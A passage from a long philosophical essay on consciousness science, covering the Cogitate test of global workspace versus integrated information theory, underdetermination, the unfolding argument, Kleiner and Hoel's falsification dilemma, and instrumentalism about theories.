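
Asking people to report their experience can affect which theory an experiment seems to support. When people press a button each time their experience changes, researchers will record frontal activity that goes with deciding and pressing, as Frässle's experiment on binocular rivalry showed. That activity will look like support for GNWT. Researchers who don't ask for reports will record less of it, and may conclude that the back of the brain is what matters.

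Researchers set out to test a theory's predictions in only 35 percent of the experiments, and they tested more than one theory in only 7 percent. Just 15 percent of the experiments challenged a theory. The individual results may still be right, but a result does little to favor one theory if supporters of a rival theory would have expected it too.

### An experiment both sides agreed on

The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others began planning an adversarial collaboration in 2018. In this kind of experiment, supporters of rival theories design a test with neutral researchers, and everyone writes down beforehand what they expect and what would count as failure. The Cogitate Consortium did this with leading supporters of GNWT and IIT, and had teams that favored neither theory collect and analyze the data.

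*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 provided data from functional MRI, which locates brain activity fairly precisely but is slow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which follows fast changes in the brain's magnetic field but locates them less well. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes are fast and precise but cover only parts of the brain. The teams used a third of the MRI and MEG data to settle their methods of analysis, then ran the final tests on the rest.

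All participants did the same task. They saw one clear picture at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a meaningless letter-like shape, facing forward, left or right. In each block of trials, participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that example, they could see the letters clearly but had no reason to pay special attention to them. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a picture whether or not it mattered to the task.

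The two camps had agreed on three tests:

| | IIT would pass if | GNWT would pass if |
|---|---|---|
| What the activity reveals | Activity at the back of the brain showed what kind of picture it was and which way it faced, and adding prefrontal activity didn't help | Prefrontal activity showed both things |
| How long it lasts | Activity at the back lasted, with information about the picture, for as long as the picture did | Prefrontal cortex ignited 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, and again after it disappeared |
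| How areas connect | Areas that prefer faces or objects stayed in synchrony with early visual areas for as long as the picture lasted | The same face and object areas briefly synchronized with prefrontal cortex |

These criteria were lenient in that a theory could pass the first test by succeeding with one pair of categories, such as faces and objects, and with the orientation of one category. The researchers also treated this test as much less important for Tononi's IIT, because that theory is about how a system's parts affect one another, not what an outsider can read from them.

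### What the recordings showed

For the first test, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. They trained it on trials where faces and objects didn't matter to the task and tested it on trials where they did. Random guessing would be right half the time. The program was right more than 95 percent of the time with the electrodes at the back of the brain, and this lasted roughly as long as the picture was shown. With the prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70 percent of the time, and this lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

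The results for face orientation were worse for GNWT. The program could tell which way a face was turned about 95 percent of the time from electrodes at the back of the brain, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It couldn't do so from prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal MRI. Prefrontal MEG gave 35 percent, and even that may have been signal leaking forward from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal electrodes to those at the back never improved the program's performance and sometimes made it worse, as supporters of IIT had predicted. But this didn't count against GNWT, since a workspace is supposed to pass information on without adding any.

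IIT also passed the second test, though not by much. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Of the 53 that responded more strongly to faces, only 8 recorded such activity. Although people presumably went on seeing which way a face was turned, information about its orientation had faded after half a second.

GNWT failed its half of this test. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responding when it appeared and again when it disappeared. A looser search found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted. The same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten places in the visual cortex, so the method could evidently detect it.

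Neither theory passed the third test. Face and object areas did synchronize with early visual areas, but for less than three-quarters of a second, at lower frequencies than predicted, and mostly in direct response to the picture appearing. The researchers then tried another measure, based on the strength of brain rhythms instead of their timing, and found brief connections with prefrontal cortex when GNWT predicted them. This result is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after the planned one had failed.

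Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They consider the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of ignition when a picture disappears the most serious challenge to GNWT. What the person sees clearly changes when a blank screen replaces the picture, so the workspace should have registered the change somehow.

### How each side read the results

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi, replying for IIT, said the results supported their view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that broadcasting is unnecessary. They admitted that their prediction about synchrony had failed, but thought this was quite possibly because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that they might have been looking at the wrong frequencies.

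The point about electrodes is fair. The claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient goes beyond the evidence, because everyone in the experiment also had a working prefrontal cortex. To show that broadcasting is unnecessary, someone would have to prevent it and find that people still saw the pictures.

Dehaene, replying for GNWT, emphasized that prefrontal cortex had ignited when pictures appeared, even when they didn't matter to the task. Critics had doubted this, and supporters of IIT had not predicted it. He thinks any physiologist would have expected the lasting activity at the back of the brain, because visual neurons keep responding selectively in people who are under anesthesia or not paying attention. He attributes that activity to unconscious processing.

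He also questioned whether people were conscious of each picture for as long as it stayed on the screen. After hundreds of pictures, they may have noticed each one briefly and then thought about something else, without noticing when it disappeared. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test showed that people had been conscious of the pictures, but it did not show for how long. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) argues more broadly that consciousness science reached an impasse by assuming that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

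Dehaene's explanation predates the results. The plan that Melloni and colleagues published in 2023 said that ignition should follow the end of a picture only if the person consciously detected that end. But nobody checked whether people did, so we can't tell from the failed prediction whether GNWT is wrong or people's minds had wandered. *GNW theoretical framework*, a later defense of GNWT, points to a larger gap. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which are about the difference between seeing something and processing it unconsciously.

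Cogitate planned a second experiment to do that, using a distracting task to make people miss some of the pictures. The 2025 paper covers only the first experiment.

### Is IIT a scientific theory?

Both camps could also say that the experiment didn't test the core of their theory. It tested where in the brain each side expects to find the processes behind consciousness, but it didn't measure phi or directly test whether being conscious of something consists in broadcasting it. If the back of the cortex turned out not to matter, a supporter of IIT could look for the highest phi somewhere else. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. Certain higher-order theorists expect to find what we see represented in prefrontal cortex, and supporters of recurrent processing theory expect to find it at the back of the cortex.

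This was one of the complaints in an open letter that more than a hundred researchers signed in September 2023, a few months after Cogitate announced its first results. They called IIT pseudoscience and objected to news reports that treated it as a leading theory and said it had now passed a serious test. They also worried about the theory's implications, for example that a grid of logic gates that isn't computing anything could be conscious if its parts were connected in the right way.

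Klincewicz and colleagues developed the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), arguing that the core claims of IIT can't be tested even in principle, partly because two systems could give identical reports and still differ in phi. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025) that IIT begins with subjective experience but explains it in objective, testable terms. They see the attack as a symptom of a crisis among researchers who assume that consciousness is a kind of computation.

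Supporters of IIT can point to the success of a method it inspired, in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The response is usually much simpler in dreamless sleep and under most anesthetics than when people are awake, which makes the method useful with patients who can't communicate. But we might also expect a complex response if information were traveling widely around the brain, so this success doesn't clearly favor IIT over GNWT.

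Integrated information theory doesn't seem to deserve the word "pseudoscience", since its supporters agreed in advance to a test and acknowledged that the theory failed part of it. The critics are right that we learned very little from Cogitate about whether consciousness is integrated information, but we learned just as little about whether it is broadcasting, and hardly anyone calls GNWT pseudoscience. The critics' stronger point is that we have some idea how to detect broadcasting in a human brain, whereas nobody can calculate phi for one.

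### Monkeys, mice and a vanishing dot

Cogitate was the first of five adversarial collaborations that the Templeton World Charity Foundation set up. In September 2025 it was still the only one with published results, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. Several teams have since published detailed plans.

Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe how they will compare GNWT and IIT in macaques and mice. They will record from individual neurons while the animals look at pictures or listen to sounds. They will also interfere with prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light that silences neurons in the mice, to see whether areas farther back still carry information about the picture or sound. This would be a big improvement on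 Cogitate, which could only show correlations.

It may not produce a clear winner, though. In this test, GNWT passes if the information in one region at the back changes in the monkeys and declines in the mice. IIT passes if the areas at the back still carry more information than expected by chance. If silencing the front of a mouse's brain weakened the information without removing it, both theories could pass. If silencing didn't weaken the information at all, a supporter of GNWT could still say that the mouse was processing the picture unconsciously. Gibbons and colleagues assume that the animals consciously perceive the pictures and sounds, but they can't ask the animals to confirm this.

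Their plan also drops ignition at the end of a picture as a direct prediction of GNWT, because it should happen only if the animal is aware that the picture has gone. This is consistent with the condition in the original plan, but it means that the result that counted most against GNWT would now count less against it.

Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with two other theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the idea that what we see can change only when the brain actively samples the world, by moving the eyes or shifting attention. The test uses an illusion in which a still dot seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. Once the dot has vanished, people either move their eyes to where it was or keep their eyes still while the display moves to produce the same image. If this idea is right,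 the dot should reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

If the dot doesn't reappear any sooner, Robinson and colleagues will count this as strong evidence against the theory. If it does reappear sooner, we will learn less, because supporters of the other two theories predict either the same result or no difference, and aren't very confident in their predictions. The team was still collecting data when it published its plan in December 2025.

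A second INTREPID experiment concerns a claim closer to the core of IIT, that the way neurons are connected can affect what we experience even if the neurons aren't firing. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of whether differences in connections distort how space looks around the blind spot, the part of each eye's view for which it has no light receptors. Few people would expect such a distortion without IIT, so finding one would be better evidence for the theory than most of what Cogitate could have found.

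Even if these experiments go well, they may not eliminate many theories. Each takes years, costs a great deal and compares only two or three of about two dozen theories. Scientists also normally revise a theory when a prediction fails, rather than abandon it. The presenters quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that "no one changes their mind" when Cogitate presented its first results in New York in 2023.

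Some researchers would rather do without such theories for now. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen with the working title "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". Goodale and Owen conclude that grand theories have not proved their worth.

### What about the burn?

Cogitate showed people faces, objects and letters, which are clear and easy to control but rarely cause pain or pleasure. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) counted 45 experiments in selected publications on theories of consciousness. Thirty-six used neutral content, nearly all of it visual. Eight were about conflicts between actions or bodily responses, and one was about sensing the inside of the body. None used pleasant or unpleasant content. Under the loosest version of their rules, they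 found 6 experiments out of 57 that did.

The publications were chosen to cover a range of influential theories, so the figures don't show how rare such experiments are in the field as a whole. Researchers have also studied pain extensively, but that research seldom tests one theory of consciousness against another.

Adding painful pictures or heat to the next experiment would help decide between the theories only if they predicted different results. Most of the theories in the audit make clear predictions about activity in the cortex, but their predictions about pleasant and unpleasant experiences are much less clear. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also point out that nobody has a validated way to tell whether someone is aware of a signal from inside the body without asking them.

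This leaves a large gap in the evidence. Even if we knew that seeing a face depended only on the back of the cortex, we couldn't assume the same of feeling a burn, because the unpleasantness of pain may depend on quite different parts of the brain.

Experiments like these could show which parts of the brain carry information about what someone sees, how long they carry it, and whether they can do so without the front of the brain. By comparing seen with unseen pictures, researchers could also find out which of this brain activity goes with seeing, if they had a reliable detection rule. With suitable predictions, they could do the same for pain. They could then give a better answer about GY, or about a patient who can't speak.

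None of the experiments addresses why broadcasting or integrated information should feel like anything. Chalmers, who co-wrote the Cogitate paper, could accept any result from it without changing his view of the hard problem, because he and physicalists would expect the same brain recordings.

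## Why does the evidence not settle which theory is right?

After Cogitate, supporters of GNWT suggested that people hadn't noticed the pictures disappear, and supporters of IIT pointed to the small number of electrodes in early visual areas. Either explanation may be right. Philosophers say that in cases like this the evidence underdetermines what we should believe.

The problem is just as common outside science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know the shopper didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

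In holist underdetermination, we can't tell from a failed prediction whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong. An auxiliary assumption is a background belief we need to draw a testable prediction from a theory, such as the belief that the instruments are working. In contrastive underdetermination, the same evidence supports two or more rival theories. Either kind can be temporary, if more evidence would settle the question, or permanent, if no possible evidence would.

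| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Holist | Before 1846, astronomers couldn't tell whether Newton's laws or their list of planets was to blame when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit | The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought we could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of our other beliefs |
| Contrastive | Violent video games may make children aggressive, or aggressive children may like violent games | Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity |

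### Neptune and Vulcan

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself. One of his examples was Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. If light was a stream of particles, as Newton thought, it should have traveled faster in water. If it was a wave, it should have traveled faster in air, and it did.

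Duhem replied that this showed only that at least one of Newton's assumptions was false, and those included assumptions about how water acts on particles of light. He thought physicists could have changed those assumptions and kept the particles, if they had cared enough to try. Even clearly refuting the particle theory wouldn't have proved that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody had thought of yet. An experiment that compares two theories of consciousness has the same limits.

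Astronomers had already faced Duhem's problem when the orbit of Uranus did not match their predictions. They could have given up Newton's laws, but instead they questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's laws, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity.

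It was reasonable to look for a planet both times, and nobody could have known beforehand that only one search would succeed. But both changes to the list of planets gave astronomers something new to look for.

### Does being able to keep a theory make it reasonable?

Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to everything we believe. He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. Suppose you believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and you go there and see none. You could give up the belief, but you could also decide that you are on the wrong street, that brick doesn't look the way you thought, or that you are hallucinating. Quine thought you could even change the laws of logic if you had to. But he expected people to make the smallest changes that would fit their experience, and he wasn't recommending these alternatives.

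In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), the philosopher Larry Laudan replied that being able to keep a belief doesn't make keeping it reasonable. When Quine says we "may" hold on to any theory, he could mean that people are psychologically capable of doing so, which is true but not very interesting. Or he could mean that doing so is always rational, and Laudan finds no good argument for that.

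Laudan also distinguishes the claim that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival from the claim that all rival theories are equally well supported. The first could be true without the second. Even if the evidence for evolution supported some other theory just as well, it wouldn't support every alternative equally well.

Laudan's reply relies on principles of good reasoning to show that pleading hallucination is unreasonable, but on Quine's view those principles are part of the web of belief and open to change too. This gap hardly matters for disputes about consciousness, because researchers on both sides mostly accept the same principles. We can ask whether those principles favor one theory over another without first defending them against Quine.

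### How to go on believing in a conscious spinal cord

Michel thinks holist underdetermination is especially bad in consciousness research, and he uses the history of experiments on headless frogs to explain why. Eduard Pflüger published experiments on these frogs in 1853, and physiologists argued about them for the next fifty years.

Headless frogs wiped acid off their legs. A frog without a brain will also swim to the surface if someone pushes it underwater. If an upside-down jar is in the way, it will swim back down, out from under the jar and up again.

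Physiologists generally agreed that adapting to an unusual situation takes consciousness, so Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord is conscious. Others thought that consciousness required the midbrain or thalamus, and others that it required the cortex. Each new observation seemed to refute somebody, but they could always find an answer:

| Observation | What it seemed to show | How opponents answered |
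|---|---|---|
| A headless frog removes acid in new ways | The spinal cord feels | Complicated behavior can be unconscious, as many eye movements are |
| People aren't usually conscious of their spinal reflexes | The spinal cord doesn't feel | People have faint sensations that they ignore or forget |
| A brainless frog sits still in water that is slowly getting hotter | The spinal cord doesn't feel | The heat has only destroyed the cord's sensitivity to temperature |
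| Some patients with brain damage report no feeling of touch on one side of the body | Touch isn't felt below the cortex | The patient has two separate consciousnesses, and only one of them can talk |

I don't think these answers are equally good. George Henry Lewes, who gave the answer about hot water, could cite an experiment in which a headless frog with only its leg in the water pulled the leg out as the temperature rose. Moritz Schiff's idea of a second consciousness is much harder to check, because it fits anything the patient says.

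By the end of the century, most physiologists had stopped believing that the spinal cord is conscious, though Michel finds that nobody had given a decisive argument against it. They may have been following fashion, but a view also gets harder to defend when it needs a new excuse for every experiment, even if each excuse is possible.

### Why detection rules are cheap to reject

Michel compares these disputes with an ordinary measurement. Suppose your theory predicts that an object will be at 20°C, and your thermometer reads 18°C. You could blame the thermometer. But if several others also read 18°C, you would have to say they are all wrong to keep your theory, and much of science and everyday life depends on thermometers. It would be much more reasonable to give up the theory.

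Researchers can't test a theory of consciousness without a rule for detecting consciousness, so when a result contradicts the theory, they can keep the theory and reject the rule. This is easy to do because many of their colleagues already doubt the rule, and any check on it would need another disputed rule. Michel argues that no detection rule is so well established that researchers couldn't reject it.

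Gustav Fechner was lying in bed one morning when he closed his eyes and was surprised to see a white image of his stovepipe. He had been facing the black pipe with his eyes open but hadn't noticed it, so he thought he must have seen it unconsciously. Someone who doesn't believe in unconscious perception can say that he saw it consciously and forgot it at once. They only have to give up the rule that people remember what they have just consciously seen.

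Michel's modern example is an objection to IIT from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2014, Aaronson showed that, according to the theory, a set of inactive logic gates could be conscious, and to any degree if the set was big enough. Aaronson considered this a decisive refutation, but Tononi accepted that the gates could be conscious and kept the theory.

Tononi's conclusion does follow from IIT, but nobody can compare it with anything the gates say or do. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, point out that a strange prediction can't refute a theory without some evidence about what the system actually experiences. Aaronson's argument assumes that something so simple and inactive isn't highly conscious. Most people would find that assumption more believable than IIT, and they have good reason to count the result against the theory, but the assumption isn't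 an observation.

Other theories have a milder version of the same problem. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that any complete theory implies that some very simple system is conscious. For example, a few neurons connected in the right way might count as a tiny global workspace. Supporters of GNWT generally deny that such a network would be conscious, but they need to say what it lacks. Albantakis, who works on IIT, thinks it would be unscientific to add a minimum size just to avoid an embarrassing result.

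### A brain with the loops taken out

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) try to show that no experiment could support IIT. Their argument applies to any theory, including recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts are connected, regardless of what the system does.

Signals can travel in loops in a feedback network, but only in one direction in a feedforward network. A burglar alarm, for example, might have a light that comes on when something moves, and a loop in the circuit that then keeps it on. After three seconds, the light is on if anything moved during that time. We could get the same result without a loop by using a chain of three circuits, one for each second, with each passing its result to the next.

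This is called unfolding a network. An alarm that had to run for an hour would need 3,600 circuits, and feedforward networks are often far bigger than the feedback networks they imitate. Mathematicians have nonetheless proved that both kinds of network can imitate any input-output function as closely as we like. According to IIT, though, a purely feedforward network has a phi of zero and so isn't conscious at all. The argument then goes roughly like this:

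1. Scientists have to study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on people's reports.
2. For any feedback network, there could be a feedforward network that responds to everything in the same way.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside doesn't tell us which one is conscious, because we are still trying to find out which inner workings go with consciousness.
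5. So if a theory implies that only the feedback network is conscious, it is either false or impossible to test.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the old tissue did. The patient still says that the drizzle sounds lovely and gives the same answers in every hearing test. A supporter of IIT might have to say that the patient no longer hears anything, but no hearing test could show it.

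We can also raise phi without changing a network's output. Suppose a feedforward network first calculates f(x) and then applies h to the result, so its output is h(f(x)). Between these two steps, we can insert a device with a very high phi that applies some function g, followed by a feedforward network that reverses g. The output is now h(g⁻¹(g(f(x)))), which is still h(f(x)), just as doubling a number and then halving it gives back the original number. With the right device in the middle, a machine could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

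The unfolding argument resembles the zombie argument, but it doesn't target physicalism in general. A physicalist can deny that zombies are possible, whereas unfolding is a mathematical result. Doerig and colleagues think GNWT escapes the argument because a feedforward network could also broadcast information, and would then be conscious according to the theory.

They also accept that phi may be a good sign of consciousness in people. Brains have to fit inside skulls, so a brain that processes a lot of information needs efficient loops. Phi would then be high in waking people because their brains are busy, whether or not phi has anything to do with what consciousness is. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) likewise concludes from this argument that neural correlates aren't enough to validate such a theory.

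### Should we believe the unfolded brain?

Supporters of IIT answer that we shouldn't treat all reports alike. Albantakis argues that we can test theories of consciousness only in healthy adults, because each of us knows from our own experience that our reports are about something. The unfolded copy of a person would make the same reports but might have no experience behind them. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes a similar reply, that what we know about the structure of the human brain gives us a reason to trust a person over an unknown system.

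Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this undermines IIT. If reports would be the same whatever someone experienced, then experience doesn't influence them, and we can't trust what people say about their experience. But Tononi bases IIT on properties that he thinks every experience has, and he relies on people's ability to recognize and describe them.

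Jackson had a similar problem when he thought that qualia have no effects, but I think it is less serious for IIT. A recording can play the words "that hurts" without any pain, but pain may still play a part when a person says them. Supporters of IIT can say that experience helps cause our reports, while something else causes the same reports in the unfolded copy.

They still need a reason to think that the copy feels nothing. If the only reason is that its phi is zero, they are assuming the theory they want to test. Suppose, though, that phi predicted people's reports in many unexpected ways, and much better than any rival measure. Then it might be reasonable to trust phi over what an unfolded copy said, just as people came to trust thermometers over touch. This would challenge step 4, because looking inside would have become a source of evidence. But nobody can yet calculate phi for a brain,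 so IIT is far from having that kind of support.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel think that the trouble isn't special to theories like IIT. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. The experimenter uses reports or behavior to infer what someone experiences, and the theory uses data about what is going on inside them to predict it. If we write o for all the data, the theory fails when

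inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience isn't one of those the theory predicts.

Suppose Ann says she sees a cat, and a theory correctly predicts this from a scan of her brain. The argument continues:

1. A theory that always gave the same prediction would be useless. So there must be some other internal data from which this one would predict that Ann doesn't see a cat.
2. If internal data can vary independently of reports, there could be a system that has those other internal data and still says that it sees a cat.
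3. We infer the same experience from the same report, so we infer that both Ann and this system see a cat.
4. The theory's predictions about them are incompatible, so at least one of the predictions doesn't match what we infer.
5. We can repeat this for every possible report. So either all our inferences from reports are wrong, or the theory is already false.

One response is to make the predictions depend on reports. On a behaviorist theory, for example, seeing a cat might just mean acting as if you see one. The prediction could then never disagree with the report, but only because it would be the same claim in different words. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if reports completely determine the data used for the predictions, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify, so we would learn nothing from the experiment.

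They suggest that this may apply to global workspace theory, at least if the theory means only that we are conscious of whatever we can report. That criticism doesn't seem to apply to the version Cogitate tested, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which includes claims about when and where the brain broadcasts information and made a prediction that failed.

Kleiner and Hoel say their argument would not refute good theories in other sciences, and they give temperature as an example. A physicist can measure how fast molecules are moving, measure the temperature separately with a thermometer, and compare the two. In consciousness research, they say, a person's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report, so we have no separate access to the experience.

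I don't find this contrast convincing as it stands. The molecules in the room also determine what the thermometer reads, and a physicalist will say that an experience is part of the physical state that produces a report. A thermometer with its red line painted at 20°C is like the system that only says it sees a cat. It will read 20°C whatever the molecules are doing, but this doesn't refute the theory that temperature depends on how molecules move, because the painted thermometer isn't measuring anything.

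But we have independent evidence against the painted thermometer, because it reads 20°C in the freezer and every other thermometer there gives a different reading. The unfolded copy of a brain never makes that kind of mistake. It says "cat" when there is a cat, and it would complain about a burn whenever you would. Kleiner and Hoel are right that its behavior gives us no grounds for doubting what it says, though they haven't shown that we must believe it.

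They also consider limiting the evidence to human reports. They object that a theory could then imply that an octopus feels nothing, and no amount of apparent pain behavior would count against it. Similar problems might arise within humans if experimenters could change the relevant brain activity without changing the report. Experiments would have to test whether this happens, and for some theories it may not.

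### A theory that needs learning

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that a broad class of functionalist theories avoids Kleiner and Hoel's objection because nobody can change the prediction while keeping the reports the same. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, replies that avoiding the objection this way makes a theory trivial, because predictions that must always change along with reports can never conflict with them.

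Hoel also extends the dilemma to theories about which program the brain runs. Any task that a computer can perform has a shortest possible program, even if nobody knows what it is. Suppose a theory implies that a brain running a longer program for the same task is conscious. If the theory doesn't imply the same for a system running the shortest program, it makes different predictions about two systems that behave identically. If it always gives the same answer for both, it depends only on what the program does, which is also what the experimenter observes.

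Hoel uses this to argue that today's language models aren't conscious. Once a model is trained, a giant table that lists a response to every input could in principle replace it, and Hoel thinks no informative theory could count a table as conscious. A fixed table couldn't replace a person, because people keep changing as they learn. Hoel therefore recommends theories on which consciousness depends on continual learning.

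Hoel assumes that some informative, testable theory of consciousness is true, and so treats trivial theories as false. But a theory could be untestable and still be true. Hoel admits that the dilemma might instead mean that science can't decide between theories of consciousness.

Learning may also help less than Hoel hopes. The table could respond as if it had learned if we gave it a record of everything that had happened so far along with each new input. Hoel says this isn't a fair replacement, because the table gets a different kind of input than the person does. That is true, but someone who saw only the responses couldn't tell the difference. If we may look at how responses are produced before deciding which ones to trust, supporters of IIT will want to do the same.

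### Is the problem permanent?

The formal arguments are about systems that nobody has built, such as a feedforward copy of a human brain, so experiments on people may still be useful. Researchers can test whether people still see pictures when something disrupts their prefrontal cortex, or whether a change in connections distorts the space around the blind spot. The results would favor some theories over others if researchers could agree on how to tell what people see. Evidence may therefore eventually settle much of what it has left open for more than 150 years.

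Underdetermination is more likely to be permanent for systems very different from us. Two theories might make the same predictions about every human being but different ones about the unfolded copy or Aaronson's logic gates. We could prefer the theory that was simpler or fitted better with the rest of science, but we might never be able to check whether it was right. Evidence may never settle the choice between physicalism and naturalistic dualism even in people, since both predict the same brain activity and reports.

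Michel says that underdetermination explains the long disagreement, but he allows that scientists might one day settle on some detection rules.

### How to raise the price

Michel notes that most researchers trust people who say "I saw it" in normal conditions, and mainly disagree about how best to collect such reports. But many of the hardest disputes are about people who say they saw or felt nothing, such as GY and the patients who felt no touch. Agreement about trusting reports of seeing something doesn't settle how far to trust these denials.

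Pointing out what else depends on a rule can make it harder to reject. Someone who follows Schiff might say that a patient who reports feeling nothing has a second consciousness in the spinal cord that feels everything. Anyone who says this should also worry about surgical patients whose legs are numbed by a spinal anesthetic and who say they can't feel the knife. If they think these patients are fine, they need to explain why the rule works in the operating room but not in the experiment.

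Researchers could also hold each other to the standard that astronomers met with Neptune. Anyone who rejects a rule should say what else we would expect to observe if they were right. Dehaene's explanation of the missing ignition in Cogitate can meet this standard. If ignition was missing because people didn't notice the pictures disappear, it should return when the task makes them notice. If it still didn't appear, he would need another explanation, and defending GNWT would start to look more like the search for Vulcan.

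It would also help to agree on the detection rules before the experiment, as the two camps in Cogitate did for brain activity. A future team could test whether people notice when each picture disappears, and state beforehand which answers will count as evidence that they noticed. Supporters of the losing theory could still reject the rule afterward, but they would have to explain why they had accepted it before seeing the results.

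## Should theories of consciousness be treated as tools?

If researchers never agree on how to detect feeling, supporters of GNWT and IIT could go on explaining away unwelcome results for another century. They could instead use whichever theory makes the best predictions, without asking whether it is true. Some philosophers and scientists think we should treat every theory this way, including the theory that matter is made of atoms.

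The idea that theories are tools goes back at least to 1543, when Copernicus's book on the motions of the planets appeared with an anonymous preface by the theologian Andreas Osiander. Osiander wrote that astronomers could never find the true causes of these motions, so their hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as the calculations matched the observations. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, thinks Osiander was trying to protect the book from the church. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Galileo insisted that the planets really do orbit the sun.

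Osiander's view was an early form of instrumentalism, which holds that theories are tools for prediction and control, and that we don't have to believe their claims about things we can't observe. Scientific realists agree that theories are useful tools, but think successful ones are also at least roughly true.

### Rivals that no observation could rule out

One modern argument against believing our theories has two premises, which Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, examines in detail:

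1. Every theory has rivals that contradict it but fit every possible observation equally well.
2. Only observations can give us a reason to believe one theory instead of another.
3. So we never have enough reason to believe what a theory says about the unobservable, although we can still use it to make predictions.

The standard example comes from Newton, who believed that the universe as a whole was absolutely at rest. Suppose he was wrong, and everything is drifting in one direction at a constant velocity u. A body that Newton would place at x after a time t is really at x + ut. The distance between two bodies is (x₁ + ut) − (x₂ + ut), which is still x₁ − x₂. Gravity depends only on masses and distances, so every force stays the same. Every acceleration stays the same too, because a constant velocity adds nothing to it. The planets therefore keep the same orbits around the sun, and Newton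 could not have measured u by any observation.

We can avoid this problem by having no opinion about how fast the universe is moving, since Newton's theory works just as well without one. The philosopher John Earman gives a more troubling example, in which curved spacetime replaces Newton's force of gravity and all the orbits stay the same. If we dropped gravity from Newton's theory, little of the theory would be left.

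Such examples are rare, and nearly all of them come from physics, so some philosophers have looked for a method that would produce a rival to any theory. André Kukla suggests adding that the world obeys the theory only while someone is watching, or that powerful beings are manipulating our experience. These rivals fit every observation, but they cast as much doubt on everyday things nobody is watching, such as the milk in the fridge, as they do on atoms. Tulodziecki points out that a method general enough to guarantee a rival for every theory threatens all knowledge, not science in particular, and that nothing guarantees every theory a serious scientific rival.

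### Three kinds of caution about atoms

The physicist Ernst Mach thought that science aims at economy of thought. The law of refraction, for example, saves us from remembering how much light bends at every angle. Mach regarded atoms as a similar aid to thinking and long resisted the idea that they were real. Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, later persuaded most physicists that atoms exist.

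The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds a milder view, constructive empiricism. He accepts that physicists mean what they say about atoms and that they may be right. But he thinks science needs only theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true, including claims about things nobody has observed yet. A chemist can use atomic theory every day and remain agnostic about whether atoms exist.

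Critics reply that if we shouldn't believe in atoms, we shouldn't believe a theory's predictions about next week either, since the evidence guarantees neither. Van Fraassen answers that we have to believe the predictions to get the full benefit of the theory, but we don't have to believe in atoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't rely on the argument about rival theories, though people often suppose he does.

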